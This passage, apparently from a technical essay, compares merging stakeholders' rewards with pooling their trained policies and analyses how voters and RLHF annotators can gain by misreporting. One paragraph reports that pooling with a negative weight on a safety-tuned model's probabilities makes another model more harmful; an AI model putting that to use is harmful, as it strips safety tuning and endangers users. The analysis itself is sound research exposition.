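| Trained on the merged reward | 1.8% | 96.5% | 1.8% | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| Log-linear pool | 1.8% | 96.5% | 1.8% | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| Linear pool | 36.6% | 26.9% | 36.6% | 6.08 | 6.08 |

As in the earlier pooling example, the compromise wins under log-linear pooling because each policy gives almost no probability to the other's favourite. Linear pooling keeps Y at 26.9%, and each stakeholder loses 2.8 points.

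A weaker penalty widens the gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, each separate policy gives Y less than once in 20,000 responses, yet their log-linear pool gives it almost every time.

### When the penalty disappears

With no penalty, the first policy always gives X and the second always gives Z. Every response then has a probability of zero under at least one policy, so all the products are zero and can't be rescaled into probabilities. A coin flip between the two policies is still possible, but it gives each stakeholder an expected 5, while Y would give each of them 9.

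A better way of merging the two policies would not help. If Y were worth only 1 to each stakeholder, the policies would be the same, but the coin flip would be better than Y. Anyone who sees only the policies cannot tell the two cases apart. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the penalty keeps every response's probability above zero, any method that uses only the policies, the reference policy and the weights can fall short of the best merged-reward policy by an arbitrarily large amount.

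Models trained without a KL term, such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3, still randomise because training stops before they become deterministic. But their probabilities depend partly on how the training went, so they are no longer a reliable record of the rewards.

### Errors in rare responses

Real training never reaches the exact optimum. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss from pooling imperfect policies goes to zero as the largest error in any of their log probabilities goes to zero. A simple version of this result follows from Kurennoy and colleagues' formula. If no log probability is wrong by more than $L$, the pooled policy's log probabilities are wrong by at most $2L$, so the pooled policy loses at most $2\beta L$.

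The difficulty is that $L$ covers every response, including those the policy almost never gives. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the first stakeholder's exact policy gives Z with probability of about $10^{-44}$. Suppose each trained policy instead gives its stakeholder's least favourite response once in a million times and is otherwise right. Nobody who used either policy would notice the difference, but the pool would give Y only 2% of the time.

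A probability of one in a million implies a reward only 1.4 points below the favourite's, when the true gap is 10. The first policy therefore behaves as if the rewards for X, Y and Z were about 10, 9 and 8.6, and the second as if they were about 8.6, 9 and 10. Averaging these implied rewards gives X and Z about 9.3 each, so both beat Y, which gets 9. The first policy almost never produces Z, so training it on its own responses gives little feedback that could correct the error.

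In general, pooling trained policies combines the rewards that the policies actually represent, which may differ from the rewards developers trained them on (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, *PoEM*, 2026).

### Unequal penalties and different starting models

If developers train the policies with different penalties $\beta_i$, the pool becomes proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\beta_i}\, r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

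A stakeholder whose policy was trained with half the penalty gets twice the influence. Developers who know the penalties can correct for this by making the pooling weights proportional to $w_i \beta_i$. The pooled policy is then the same as one trained on the intended sum, with a penalty equal to the weighted average of the $\beta_i$.

Since doubling a stakeholder's rewards acts like halving the penalty, log-linear pooling inherits the problem of units that affects sums of rewards.

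If the policies started from different reference models, a modified form of the identity still holds. Merging the policies gives the same policy as training on the merged reward with the log-linear pool of their references as the reference model. This pooled reference may be a model nobody would have chosen to start from.

The weights need not sum to one if developers also include the reference policy. Hamidieh and colleagues write the general pool as

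$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\sum_k \alpha_k} \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\alpha_k}.$$

With two policies and weights of 1, this is $\pi_1 \pi_2 / \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy for the sum of the two rewards instead of their average.

A weight can also be negative, which has the effect of training against a reward without further training. Shi and colleagues combined a model tuned towards better responses, with a weight of 5, and one tuned towards safer responses, with a weight of −4. The harmlessness score fell to −14.88, from −8.26 for the first model alone. Anyone with access to a safety-tuned model's probabilities can therefore use them to make another model more harmful.

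### Protecting the worst-off stakeholder

The identity covers weighted sums of rewards. Other ways of merging rewards can produce policies that no log-linear pool with weights summing to one matches. Suppose developers score each response by the lower of the two stakeholders' rewards, which is 0 for X, 9 for Y and 0 for Z. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy produces Y 99.98% of the time, while no such pool of the two stakeholders' policies produces it more than 96.5% of the time.

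Another version of the same idea does produce a log-linear pool. In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) look for the policy under which the worst-off stakeholder does best, measuring how well each stakeholder does by average reward minus the KL penalty. They first subtract a constant from each stakeholder's rewards for each prompt, then prove that the best policy for these adjusted rewards is a log-linear pool. Their algorithm finds the weights by sampling responses from the reference policy, without further reinforcement learning.

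The constant determines who counts as worst off. After the subtraction, stakeholder $i$'s penalised value for a policy $\pi$ is $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$, the amount they lose compared with having their own policy. The method therefore minimises the largest such loss. A stakeholder with low rewards under every policy gets no special protection, because their own policy would not have done much better.

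### Pooling one step at a time

A language model generates one token at a time. Sampling from the exact pool generally requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, so practical methods pool the next-token probabilities instead, which usually gives a different result.

Kurennoy and colleagues give an example with two-token responses. Both policies choose 0 as the first token with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. After a 0, both choose the second token with equal probability. After a 1, one policy chooses 0 with probability 90% and the other chooses 1 with probability 90%. Token-by-token pooling starts with a 1 five eighths of the time, because both policies give the first token the same probabilities. The exact pool also accounts for the later difference, which multiplies the total weight of responses starting with 1 by $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.6$, so both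 starts become equally likely.

The vote on rebuilding the website went wrong in a similar way. An exact log-linear pool compares complete responses, much as a vote on complete plans does.

Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a way to correct the error. The system writes several responses token by token and records how strongly the policies disagreed along each one. It starts with the first response and considers the others in turn. It always switches to a response with less disagreement, and sometimes to one with more. In the example, considering one other response lowers the probability of starting with a 1 from 62.5% to 53.1%. In problems small enough to calculate exactly, this first step removed about 70–95% of the average error.

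Long responses remain difficult because the method can only choose among responses it has already generated. If a response consists of independent copies of the two-token example, the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with its length. The paper's formula gives a scale of about 25 candidates for 100 copies and about $10^{14}$ for 1,000.

A similar issue arises with diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in many steps, drawing each new version of the image from a bell curve. Log-linear pooling is easy at any single step, because the weighted product of bell curves is another bell curve. If two policies have equal spread and centres at 0 and 4, log-linear pooling with equal weights gives a bell curve centred at 2, while linear pooling would keep separate humps at 0 and 4.

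Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) pool a trained image model with its own reference model in *DeRaDiff*. The reference model is the best policy for a stakeholder who is indifferent between all images, so the identity covers this case too. Giving the trained model a weight of $\lambda$ is equivalent to retraining it with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. They trained versions of the image generator SDXL at six penalty strengths and checked whether pooling one version with the reference model could imitate another. On PickScore, a learned measure of image preference, the average error was 0.00036, about a quarter of the standard deviation they report for the scores. Their theorem covers weights up to 1, and image quality deteriorated at weights well above that.

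Pooling at every step only approximates pooling finished images. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, get an exact result by changing the training objective. They reward each step for how much it would improve the final image if the original model carried out all the later steps. This step reward is linear in the reward for the finished image, so the identity holds at each step. The proof covers only the new objective, so a model trained on the reward for finished images could still behave differently.

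### Averaging the networks

Pooling probabilities means running every stakeholder's model for each token. Averaging the models' network weights produces a single network, so only one model has to run. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) made this method popular by training one copy of a model on each reward and then averaging the parameters. Users could choose the proportions after training, whereas training on summed rewards requires a new run for each choice.

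"Rewarded Soups" relies on two working hypotheses. The first is that an averaged network scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the original networks' scores. The second is that no other network reachable by the same kind of training beats the averaged ones on every reward. The paper proves approximate versions of these for a simplified case in which the networks stay close together.

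They also tested the method on LLaMA-7B, using two reward models for each of several text tasks. To compare it with training on summed rewards, they measured the area between each method's best trade-offs and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Neither method was clearly better overall, as averaging scored 0.367 against 0.340 for summed rewards on news summaries, and 1.176 against 1.186 on summaries of Reddit posts.

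*A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) helps explain why averaging can work. It shows that a small change $\tau$ to the parameters changes each log probability by an amount roughly proportional to $\tau$. Averaging small parameter changes therefore roughly averages the log probabilities, which is log-linear pooling. The error grows with the square of the change, so the approximation gets worse as training moves the models further from their starting point.

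Shi and colleagues prove that, even with exact training and a KL penalty, averaging the networks' parameters may not produce the best policy for the merged reward, however the average is weighted. They also point out that averaging two networks can give a bad result even when the two behave identically. For example, reversing the sign of two matrices in an attention layer leaves its output unchanged, because the layer uses only their product, but averaging the reversed network with the original would cancel those matrices out. The result therefore depends on how a network stores its behaviour, which is unrelated to what the stakeholders want.

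Averaging the models' parameters is exactly the same as log-linear pooling of their next-token distributions in one case, when the models differ only in a final linear layer.

### Tests on trained models

The most direct test of the identity is to compare pooled policies with a model trained on the combined reward. Hamidieh and colleagues trained small language models on 20 automatically computed rewards, such as readability, formality and vocabulary diversity. For comparison, they combined 2 to 16 of these rewards at a time and trained a separate model on each combination. They also tested learned reward models, mathematics and tool use. Pooling recovered most of the gain from training on the combined reward, and its errors were often about as large as the difference between two training runs on the same reward.

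On the automatic rewards, they sometimes had to strengthen the pool. The identity assumes that training preserves the scale of the reward, but their training recipes discarded it, so a model moved about the same distance from the reference whatever it was trained on. When training changed the policies in different directions, the changes partly cancelled in the pool, leaving it closer to the reference than the directly trained model.

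Shi and colleagues compared token-by-token pooling with weight averaging and with training on summed rewards. In a test with LLaMA2-7B models tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, pooling improved the overall reward by 12.8% over weight averaging when all three objectives were weighted equally. It did worse than training on summed rewards when balancing harmlessness and humour. Pooling also did badly in *EMORL* (2025), which reports a fluency score of only 0.1575 for a pool of models trained on different objectives. Combining the models' hidden states, the internal values from which they compute token probabilities, worked better.

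Few studies compare log-linear with linear pooling directly. *LAPO* (2026) mixes a base model with a fine-tuned reference model and tests the mixtures on 500 held-out problems. The best log-linear mixture solved 55.6%, the best linear one 50.6%, and the fine-tuned model alone 39.8%. The base and fine-tuned models did not represent stakeholders with opposed aims, so the result is weak evidence about compromises like Y.

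Wang and colleagues tested their method on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with Qwen 2.5-7B. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with the reference model's. The table gives each method's lowest win rate across the three objectives.

| Method | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear pool with fitted weights | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Equal average of network weights | 44.8% | 50.0% |
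| Training on the lowest of the three rewards | 44.6% | 46.1% |

The pool ranked first both times, although with the weaker penalty it lost to the reference model on helpfulness more often than it won. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because only the pool had fitted weights and the third method used different reward models.

Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025, *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*) treat weight averaging and summed rewards as two ends of a scale. Their method trains a separate copy of the model for each reward, averages the copies every few steps, and continues from the average. With plain gradient descent, averaging after every step is the same as training on the summed reward, provided the copies are weighted the same way as the rewards. Averaging only once, at the end, is the rewarded-soups method. They report the following average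 scores on three tasks, each with three equally weighted objectives.

| Method | Molecules | DNA sequences | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | 1.291 | 0.567 | 0.453 |
| Averaging once at the end | 1.306 | 0.567 | 0.473 |
| Averaging repeatedly | 1.402 | 0.593 | 0.485 |

The molecule and DNA scores include only outputs that no other output from the same model beat on every objective. Repeated averaging did best on all three tasks, but its molecules were less balanced across the objectives than the other two methods' molecules. For the summaries, Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of merging weights for each averaging method and kept the best, which gave those methods an advantage over summed rewards.

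In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained one specialist model on easy software-agent tasks, another on harder ones, and a third model on both sets. Merging the specialists with two refined forms of weight averaging produced models that completed 14.3% and 15.5% of the 168 test tasks, while the jointly trained model completed 16.1%. These differences were not statistically significant. With partial credit, the joint model was clearly ahead, scoring 0.54 against 0.45 and 0.46. Each model was trained only once, and the specialists had practised different tasks but pursued the same objective.

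The objectives in these comparisons are mostly criteria or skills. None of the comparisons merges policies trained for groups of people who want opposite responses to the same prompt, which is the case closest to the committee's.

### Which disagreements remain

The three overseers now use log-linear pooling instead of a majority vote. Their rewards were 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for acting, and 0.6 each for refusing. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference policy is equally likely to act or refuse.

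| | Probability of acting |
|---|---|
| Overseer 1's policy | 98.2% |
| Overseer 2's policy | 26.9% |
| Overseer 3's policy | 26.9% |
| Log-linear pool | 66.1% |
| Trained on the merged reward | 66.1% |
| Linear pool | 50.7% |

Two of the three policies favour refusing, so a majority vote still refuses. The log-linear pool favours acting because the first policy's preference is much stronger than those of the other two. Merging policies therefore no longer conflicts with merging rewards if we use log-linear pooling, but the conflict remains under majority voting, and linear pooling still gives different probabilities.

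The identity does not determine how each overseer's reward should depend on the criteria. Under the stricter rule from the same example, an overseer gives acting a reward of 1 only if they think both criteria hold, so the three rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Merging the rewards and log-linear pooling of the policies both give a 6.5% chance of acting. If the overseers instead decide each criterion by majority vote and then train a policy on the result, the policy acts 98.2% of the time. The discursive dilemma therefore remains, but it is now between merging the criteria and merging the overall rewards.

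## Who can gain by misreporting: the theory

So far the committee members have voted honestly, but a member who knows how the group will combine the answers may get a better result by answering falsely. Dietrich and List began studying this problem in judgment aggregation with their 2007 paper on the tenure committee. They found that voting on the conclusion leaves less room for manipulation than voting on the premises. That advantage depends on the conclusion being a single yes-or-no question, so it disappears when stakeholders choose among three or more policies.

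### One false vote

Member 3 thinks the candidate is good at research but poor at teaching, and so opposes tenure. Under the premise-based procedure, the candidate gets tenure if Member 3 votes honestly, but Member 3 can block it by voting falsely.

| Member 3's vote on research | Votes for the teaching | Votes for the research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (honest) | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Tenure |
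| No (false) | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | No tenure |

Member 2 could achieve the same by voting against the teaching. Under the conclusion-based procedure, member 3 could lie only by voting for tenure. That would turn a two-to-one refusal into a two-to-one approval, which is the opposite of what member 3 wants.

When the conclusion requires every premise, only its opponents can gain by lying about the premises. Someone who favours tenure already accepts both premises, so an honest ballot helps the candidate as much as any ballot could. With honest votes, the premise-based procedure accepts the conclusion whenever the conclusion-based one does, and *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* proves that only conclusions of this form guarantee that result. If an AI assistant may act only when an action is both lawful and useful, overseers who lie to get their way will make it refuse more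 often. If either condition were enough, only the action's supporters could gain by lying.

### Opportunity and incentive

The downside of member 3's lie is that the committee now records the candidate as poor at research. Whether the lie is worthwhile depends on how much member 3 cares about the record.

Dietrich and List therefore separate the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. Someone has an opportunity if they disagree with the group on a proposition and could make the group agree with them on it by misreporting their judgments. A rule is non-manipulable if it never offers such an opportunity. An incentive exists only if the person prefers the whole new result to the old one. A rule is strategy-proof for a given kind of preference if nobody with such preferences ever does better by misreporting.

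The two conditions are equivalent if preferences respect closeness, meaning that a person likes one result at least as much as another whenever it matches their judgments everywhere the other does. People's preferences do not always respect closeness. In an example from the paper, the owner of an oil company believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but wants the group to deny it, because a yes would raise the company's taxes. The owner would misreport this belief even as a dictator, whose reported judgments automatically become the group's.

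Preferences can also fail to respect closeness when decisions depend on each other. In the website example, the stakeholders voted separately on three steps, although the budget covered only two. Majority voting on each step is non-manipulable. Yet honest votes take the site offline, which is worth 0 to stakeholder 1. If stakeholder 1 falsely votes against the search function, the agent translates the pages and sets up payment, and the site stays online, which is worth 2. Stakeholder 1 prefers this result even though it matches their judgments on fewer steps.

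*Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) notes that judgment aggregation has no canonical definition of manipulation and compares three. A claim that a voting rule "cannot be manipulated" is therefore incomplete without an account of what the voters want.

### Which rules leave no opportunity

Dietrich and List prove that, if people may submit any consistent and complete judgments, a rule is non-manipulable on a set of propositions if and only if it is independent and monotonic on that set.

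One direction of the proof is short. Independence means that, of all your answers, only the one on a given proposition can affect the group's answer on it. Monotonicity means that changing your answer never moves the group's answer the opposite way. So answering honestly is the best you can do on each proposition.

For the other direction, suppose a rule is not independent. Then there are two sets of ballots with the same votes on tenure but opposite group verdicts on it. If we change the first set into the second one person at a time, the verdict flips at some point, even though the person whose ballot changed gives the same answer on tenure both times. One of the two verdicts contradicts that answer. If the person's honest ballot led to that verdict, they could have got the verdict they wanted by submitting the other ballot. Member 3's lie works this way, since both of member 3's ballots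 oppose tenure.

The parity rule shows how people can gain by misreporting when a rule is not monotonic. It accepts a proposition when an odd number of people accept it, so anyone who disagrees with the group on a question can reverse the result by voting against their own opinion.

The theorem doesn't require the group's judgments to be consistent or complete, and rules that resist manipulation often fail one of those tests.

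| Rule | Non-manipulable on the premises? | Non-manipulable on the conclusion? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every proposition | Yes | Yes | Can contradict itself |
| Premise-based procedure | Yes | No | Can be manipulated |
| Conclusion-based procedure | Yes, because it takes no view on them | Yes | Leaves the premises open |
| High supermajority quota | Yes | Yes | Can leave any question open |

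### Only a dictatorship is left

Dietrich and List also prove that these drawbacks are unavoidable on many agendas. Suppose the group's judgments must always be consistent and complete, and every proposition except logical truths and contradictions can be accepted or rejected, depending on the votes. If the agenda is path-connected, which for a finite agenda is equivalent to being totally blocked, the only non-manipulable rules are dictatorships.

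Most of the proof follows from results already covered. A non-manipulable rule is independent and monotonic. It must also accept any proposition $p$ that everyone accepts. To see why, start from some ballots for which the group accepts $p$, and replace them one at a time with ballots that accept $p$. No replacement can make the group reject $p$. The argument about overlapping winning coalitions then shows that the group always adopts one particular person's judgments.

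Like the earlier dictatorship theorems, this result covers the tenure committee only if the connection rule is on the agenda, as it is in Dietrich and List. Terzopoulou and Endriss leave the rule out in *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, and note that the agenda is then not path-connected. Without the rule on the agenda, the committee can avoid both manipulation and dictatorship by requiring unanimity for a yes.

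The theorem is modelled on the best-known result about strategic voting, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. Their theorem is about rules that always pick a single winner from people's rankings of the options. If people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof.

Majority voting on three unrelated yes-or-no questions has eight possible outcomes and no dictator, yet it is strategy-proof for people whose preferences respect closeness. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* explains that this does not contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because deriving preferences from closeness rules out many rankings. For example, someone who would answer yes to all three questions cannot prefer three noes to two yeses and a no, a preference the theorem allows.

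### Caring about the verdict or the reasons

Dietrich and List describe two kinds of voter who care about only part of the agenda. Voters with outcome-oriented preferences care only whether the group reaches the conclusion they judge to be right, while voters with reason-oriented preferences care only whether it gets the premises right.

The premise-based procedure is strategy-proof for reason-oriented voters, because it takes a majority vote on each premise, but not for outcome-oriented voters, as member 3's false vote shows. The conclusion-based procedure is strategy-proof for both kinds of voter.

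Supporters of deliberative democracy often expect voters to care about reasons, while economists often assume that they care about outcomes. Which kind of voter is more common is an empirical question. A judgment on a premise can also have consequences of its own, for example by setting a precedent. Overseers therefore have some incentive to report honestly what they find lawful if their findings will guide decisions on later requests.

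Many people presumably care about both the premises and the conclusion. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that the premise-based procedure is strategy-proof if voters care equally about every question and there is a single conclusion that requires either all the premises or any one of them. To change the conclusion, a liar has to reverse the group's judgment on at least one premise where the group had agreed with the liar. The liar therefore gains the group's agreement on one question and loses it on at least one other. Member 3, for instance, agrees with the committee only on research before lying and only on tenure afterwards.

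This protection can fail when several conclusions rest on the same premises. Suppose "lawful" and "serves the user" decide both whether the assistant may copy the competitor's reviews and whether it may store them. The third overseer, who thinks copying serves the user but is unlawful, can block both actions by falsely voting that it does not serve the user. The overseer then gets the answer it wants on both actions and loses only on whether copying serves the user. *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation* (Botan and Endriss, 2020) gives a similar example with two logical formulas as conclusions.

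### When everyone votes strategically

If all voters are outcome-oriented, the two procedures can reach the same verdict. Under the premise-based procedure, someone who wants tenure can never do better than to vote yes on every premise, whatever everyone else does, and someone who opposes it can never do better than to vote no on every premise. Both strategies are called weakly dominant. The committee would then vote as follows.

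| | Honest view of teaching | Honest view of research | Wants tenure? | Strategic vote on teaching | Strategic vote on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Each premise now gets exactly as many votes as tenure would have got in a direct vote, so the committee refuses tenure, as it does under the conclusion-based procedure. Dietrich and List prove that the outcomes match in this way for any combination of opinions when the conclusion requires either all the premises or at least one of them, and they call the procedures strategically equivalent. The same argument works for a rule such as "at least two of four criteria", because an extra yes never counts against the conclusion.

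The procedures still leave different records. Under the premise-based procedure, the committee officially finds the candidate poor at both teaching and research, although majorities actually think she is good at each. That procedure's main attraction was that it gives the group reasons for its decision, but with these voters the reasons are false.

Strategic voting can also correct a bad result. In the negligence case, when the judges voted honestly on the conditions, the court awarded damages that all three opposed. If the judges care only about the verdict, they all vote no on every condition and the court refuses damages.

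### Three or more policies

Voters can't gain by misreporting in a tenure vote because it has only two possible outcomes. The same is true of a majority vote between two finished policies, where a false vote can only help the policy the voter likes less.

With three policies, a stakeholder can gain by misreporting. Suppose five stakeholders vote on whether an AI should answer a kind of request in full, answer it with a warning, or refuse. The policy with the most votes wins, and ties go to the full answer. Two stakeholders favour the full answer, two favour the warning, and the fifth ranks refusing first and the warning second. If all vote honestly, the full answer wins the tie. If the fifth stakeholder votes for the warning instead, the warning wins three to two.

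A cleverer voting rule cannot solve this in general, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem applies directly to votes over policies if stakeholders may rank the policies in any order. It does have exceptions when one of its conditions fails:

- When an odd number of stakeholders choose how to mix two finished policies, the group can adopt the median of their favourite proportions. Someone whose favourite is above the median can move it only by reporting a number below it. Since preferences here are single-peaked, that makes the result worse for them.
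- The group can draw one stakeholder at random and adopt that person's favourite policy. A ballot matters only if its owner is drawn, so nobody gains by lying. This is linear pooling, which can miss a compromise everyone likes.

Asking for a complete ranking of the policies, instead of one winner, doesn't help much either. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that people want the group's ranking to differ from their own on as few pairs of options as possible. Strategy-proofness is then easier to satisfy than under Dietrich and List's definition, which has to hold for every preference that respects closeness. But with five or more options, no rule that treats voters alike and respects unanimous preferences is strategy-proof for any even number of voters. With four options, the same is true when the number of voters is a multiple of four. A computer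 search settled the two smallest cases, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked the theorem. With three options, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements in total, is strategy-proof if it breaks ties suitably.

Lederer also measures how much a voter can gain by lying. The measure is the worst-case ratio between the number of pairs the group ranks the voter's way after a lie and the number after an honest vote. With five options, the ratio is between 5 and 10 for the Kemeny rule and 3 for a rule that orders options by the worst rank anyone gives them. For Borda count it has no upper limit, because someone who gets no pair their way by voting honestly may get some by lying. In the idealised case, ordinary reward learning ranks responses by Borda count, which is a reason to ask whether annotators can exploit it.

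### Partial protection

Lying might be harmless in practice if people cannot work out which lie would help. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* proves that deciding whether someone can manipulate the premise-based procedure is NP-complete for voters who care equally about every question. The proof describes a committee of three in which the third member gains only by finding premises that make a complicated formula true, which is a standard hard problem. But Endriss notes that the result is about the worst case and agendas with large formulas. Under a rule like the university's, an outcome-oriented opponent only has to vote no on everything.

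Lack of information can be a better barrier to misreporting. Terzopoulou and Endriss describe a five-person committee voting on a tenure candidate's research, teaching and service. Alice approves the research and service but not the teaching, so she opposes tenure. If everyone voted honestly, research and teaching would each pass three to two, service would pass four to one, and the candidate would get tenure. Alice could block tenure by voting against the research, but voting against the service would change nothing. If she cares only about tenure, she can vote no on all three without knowing anything about her colleagues. But if she also cares, less strongly, about an accurate record, she needs to know how the others will vote. If the teaching is going to fail anyway, lying about the research could only make the record worse. Terzopoulou and Endriss assume that people lie only when they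 are sure it cannot hurt them. They prove that withholding a negligible amount of information then makes the premise-based procedure strategy-proof for voters like Alice.

Another approach limits manipulation to cases where the majority judgments are inconsistent. Botan and Endriss study voters who care equally about every question and a family of rules that includes the distance-based rule from the tenure example. They prove that such voters cannot gain by lying if the majority judgments are consistent either before or after the lie.

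The tenure committee illustrates the second case. Honest votes produce a three-way tie that includes member 3's own judgment set. If member 3 falsely votes against the research, the majority judgments become consistent and the rule adopts them: good teaching, poor research, no tenure. This result differs from member 3's view on two questions, as do the other two sets in the original tie, so member 3 gains nothing. If member 3 cared only about tenure, however, the lie would help, because it replaces a possible yes with a certain no. Ties also complicate the definition of a gain. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) distinguishes lies after which every tied outcome is better than every honest one from lies after which at least one is.

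Rules that are safe against one liar may not be safe against several. *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*, by Botan, Novaro and Endriss, extends the theory to groups who coordinate their lies. Suppose five overseers vote by majority on three unrelated requests. Two of them reject all three requests, and the other three each reject a different request and accept the remaining two. If everyone is honest, every request fails with two votes out of five, so each of those three overseers gets their way only on the request they reject. If the three agree to vote yes on everything, all the requests pass and each of them gets their way on two.

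### Misreporting with a shared aim

Dietrich and List's voters want the group to agree with them. Overseers may instead want the group to be right, and treat their own opinions as evidence that could be wrong. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) shows that people with this aim may have reason to vote against their own opinion even under the conclusion-based procedure.

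The reason is that a vote matters only when the others are one short of the threshold, and that fact is itself evidence. Suppose five overseers decide whether an action is safe, and it goes ahead if at least four vote yes. Safe and unsafe actions are equally common, each overseer is independently right 80% of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An overseer who thinks the action is unsafe affects the result only if exactly three of the other four vote yes. If those four are honest, the odds that the action is safe are then

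$$4^3 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 4,$$

or 80%, even after counting the overseer's own doubts. The overseer should therefore vote yes. Honest voting by everyone is not an equilibrium here, although nobody wants to mislead the group.

The premise-based procedure does not remove this problem, but it gives voters at least as many options. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that it can reproduce any equilibrium of the conclusion-based procedure in which all voters use the same strategy. Voters do this by ignoring the separate premises and submitting one fixed set of answers for yes and another for no, as in Dietrich and List's equilibrium.

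## Misreporting when people train a model

Annotators compare responses instead of voting on premises or conclusions, but they can still misreport by choosing the response that someone with different preferences would choose. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that annotators can benefit from misreporting under existing training methods, and that completely removing the incentive to misreport can greatly reduce welfare. The theorems are about learned rewards and policies, so they apply to model training without an analogy to committees.

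### One labeler changes the policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues call annotators labelers and assume that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features. In an example adapted from theirs, response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). The true weights of the three labelers are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1).

| | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
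| Labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum if everyone is honest | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1, reporting the weights (1, −2) | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sum after the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A policy trained on the summed rewards gives response a if everyone reports honestly and response b after the false report. The false report raises labeler 1's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the total true reward from 1.5 to 0.75.

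Labelers report weights only indirectly, through their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest labeler 1 picks b over a 56% of the time, and someone with the weights (1, −2) picks it 78% of the time. Labeler 1 can also report (5, 0), which keeps their true order for every pair of responses and still makes b win, by 3.75 to 3.5. To do this, they only have to choose more consistently than their mild preference would lead them to, which a developer could easily mistake for careful work.

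A majority vote between a and b resists the manipulation, because labeler 1 loses two to one whatever they report. Taking the median of each weight separately also resists it. The medians are (0, 1), which favours a, and labeler 1 can't move them because the other two labelers agree on both weights.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two published methods for learning from people who disagree are not strategy-proof. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of the summed rewards, so it fails in the way just described. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler. Suppose there are two labelers, with weights (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). The second gets 0.5 from a and 0.375 from b, so with honest reports the method picks a. If the first reports (1, −1), a seems to be worth nothing to them and the method picks b, which they prefer. (If the method may randomise, it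 gives b 57% of the time, which is still a gain for the first labeler.)

One strategic labeler can destroy almost all the welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare would otherwise achieve. The proof adds a feature that no labeler cares about. To illustrate, suppose ten labelers have the weights (0.1, 0, 0) and an eleventh has (0, 1, 0). Response a has the features (0.9999, 0, 0) and response b has (0, 0.01, 0.99995). If everyone reports honestly, a's total is about 1 and b's is 0.01, so a is chosen. If the eleventh labeler instead reports (0, 0, 1), as if only the third feature mattered to them, b's total rises to 0.99995, just above a's, and b is chosen. This lowers the true total by 99% and gains the eleventh labeler 0.01.

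This works because one labeler can report a preference as strong as those of the other ten combined. Normalising each labeler's rewards to run from 0 to 1 would prevent this when there are two responses, because adding the rewards then amounts to a majority vote. But with three responses, normalised sums can still be manipulated. Suppose the responses are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to one labeler and 0.3, 1 and 0 to another. The second response wins with a total of 1.5. If the first labeler claims that the second response is worth 0, the first response wins by 1.3 to 1.

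### What strategy-proofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove a limit on every possible method. With $k$ labelers, any strategy-proof method has a worst-case welfare ratio of at most $1/k$. The ratio divides the total reward from the method's policy by the highest total that any policy could achieve. With ten labelers, for example, some set of preferences leaves the method with no more than about a tenth of the achievable welfare, however many comparisons it collects. (One step of the proof assumes at least four labelers.)

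The proof turns a voting problem into a training problem and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If the method may randomise, the proof uses an extension of that theorem, under which a strategy-proof rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose five labelers each value a different favourite response at 1, a shared second choice at 0.99, and everything else at almost nothing. A dictatorship picks one labeler's favourite, for a total value of about 1, but the shared second choice would give 4.95. Rules restricted to two options don't help much, because with enough responses available, they rarely include the shared second choice.

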